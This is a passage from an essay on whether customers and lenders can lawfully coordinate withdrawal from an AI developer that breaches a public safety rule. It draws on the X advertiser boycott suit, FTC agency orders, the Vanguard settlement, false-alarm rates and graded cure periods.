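Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case because she found that the company hadn't shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. She noted that X had not alleged that the boycott would help a competing social media company corner the market (Business Standard, *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*). She dismissed the case "with prejudice", so X can't file it again (Newsmax, *Musk's X Lawsuit Over Ad Boycott Dismissed*, 2026).

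Lawyers dispute her reasoning. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues that she confused whether the alleged boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses were of a kind it could sue over. The institute supports neither side. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, contends that when buyers bargain jointly, the harm falls directly on the company they are bargaining with, even if none of its competitors is involved. If the appeal court agreed, a developer would find it easier to sue its former customers.

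In August, X asked the Fifth Circuit to revive its advertiser boycott suit (Koenig, 2026, *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). In November, the brands replied that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk's takeover (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

The federation won in court, but it had announced within days of the lawsuit that it would wind GARM down. Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reports that the settlement bars the federation from creating anything similar. A body that publishes a rule for AI breaches could be just as vulnerable, since a developer with billions of dollars might not need to win a lawsuit to make a small non-profit stop.

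The case against the advertising agencies is more worrying for a public rule, because the common standard itself was the alleged offence. According to the FTC, agencies should compete to offer clients the best brand-safety tools, and they shielded themselves from that competition by agreeing on a minimum standard. All six of the largest agencies, now including Havas, have accepted orders or proposed orders, according to a later FTC announcement.

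To settle an antitrust suit by 13 states, Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million and promised not to influence a company's conduct by threatening to withdraw investments (Kelley Drye, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*, 2026). One of the world's largest shareholders has thus ruled out the kind of threat that joint withdrawal depends on. The surviving claims against BlackRock and State Street are those Iowa and Nebraska brought on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026).

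### Whether separate decisions are safer

Supporters of a public rule could argue that it avoids these problems because each customer reads the rule and decides for itself to leave, without agreeing to anything. Section 1 requires an agreement, so separate decisions should be lawful even if every customer makes the same one on the same day.

This is broadly right, but X's defeat is weak evidence for it. The judge reportedly ruled that even the conspiracy X described would not amount to an antitrust claim, and did not rely on the brands' argument that they had acted independently. If the appeal court rejects that ruling, the brands will have to rely much more on that argument.

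The order against the agency WPP gives some idea of what regulators will allow. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) lets WPP make everyday business decisions by itself. But even when it decides alone, WPP can't rely on lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint, diversity policies or adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party. It can use such a list when a client expressly asks for it, but it can't offer that client's list to another client. Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* reads this exception as leaving room for individual brands' preferences while preventing coordination through shared lists.

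The order is a settlement in which WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and it doesn't mention AI safety, so it doesn't make it illegal to publish a definition of a breach. But it suggests that an intermediary, such as a consultancy that chooses AI models for 200 companies, would be safer if each company told it in writing to avoid developers with an unresolved breach than if it applied that policy to all of them on its own initiative.

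Courts can also infer an agreement from separate decisions. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and proposed new terms for cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the distributors' response, since each had known that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if they all went along with it. Focal points depend on similar common knowledge, so relying on one may carry legal risk.

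Courts treat it as a sign of conspiracy when a company does something that would hurt it unless others did the same. X accused the advertisers of acting against their own economic interests. A customer that leaves only because it expects others to leave could therefore look like a conspirator. It could protect itself by recording its own reasons, such as a security review or a cheaper alternative, before it decides.

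The publisher of a rule can reduce the risk by announcing only whether a breach has occurred, without urging anyone to withdraw. But customers coordinate better when they also have a common date and a clear idea of what leaving means, and a rule that provides these more closely resembles the letter to the distributors. A regulator could legally set the date within its own powers. Otherwise, the details may be safest in the developer's own contracts. If a developer offers every customer the same right to leave within 30 days of a finding, the customers have not agreed to anything with each other, and the developer has little basis to object when they use that right.

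### False alarms and essential suppliers

Automatic withdrawal clauses prevent people from excusing a real breach, but also force them to act on a mistaken finding. Suppose a developer has a breach in 5% of quarters, and a test detects 90% of breaches but also falsely reports a breach in 5% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the test would produce 45 correct reports and about 48 false ones, so just over half of the withdrawals would punish the developer for a breach that hadn't happened.

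A second check with the same error rates, based on different evidence, would confirm about 41 of the real breaches and only two of the false ones. This is a strong reason to leave time between the first finding and the heaviest sanction. The second check would help much less if both checks relied on the same faulty log.

Even a correct finding of a breach can cause harm if everyone withdraws support at the same time. Hospitals and utilities may depend on the developer's models, and its rivals may not have enough spare capacity to replace them immediately. A developer bankrupted by the withdrawal would still have its models but might be unable to pay the people who keep them secure.

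Customers and lenders could reduce these dangers by agreeing to graded steps in their separate contracts with the developer. On the day of a finding, customers would stop buying additional services and lenders would stop lending new money. If the developer hadn't fixed the problem after 30 days, customers would move work that other suppliers could easily do. If the problem remained after 90 days, both groups would leave, except where leaving immediately would endanger life.

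Loans and government contracts commonly allow time to fix a problem, which lawyers call a cure period. But a developer that can always avoid full withdrawal by fixing things later can profit from its first breach. If skipping a precaution saves it 10 and the initial freeze on new business costs it 4, it still gains 6 by repairing the damage within 30 days. To deter this, the freeze would have to cost more than 10, or a second breach within a year would have to lead straight to full withdrawal. The cure period also gives the developer time to make private offers to its most important customers, so the contracts should make the later steps hard to waive.

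A developer has more reason to fix the problem if it knows what will bring its customers back. The contracts could, for example, end the freeze as soon as outside testers confirm the repair. Customers that have already moved elsewhere wouldn't have to return, and some wouldn't want to pay to switch a second time. Lenders could more easily promise to resume lending on the original terms, which might be the strongest incentive for a developer short of cash.
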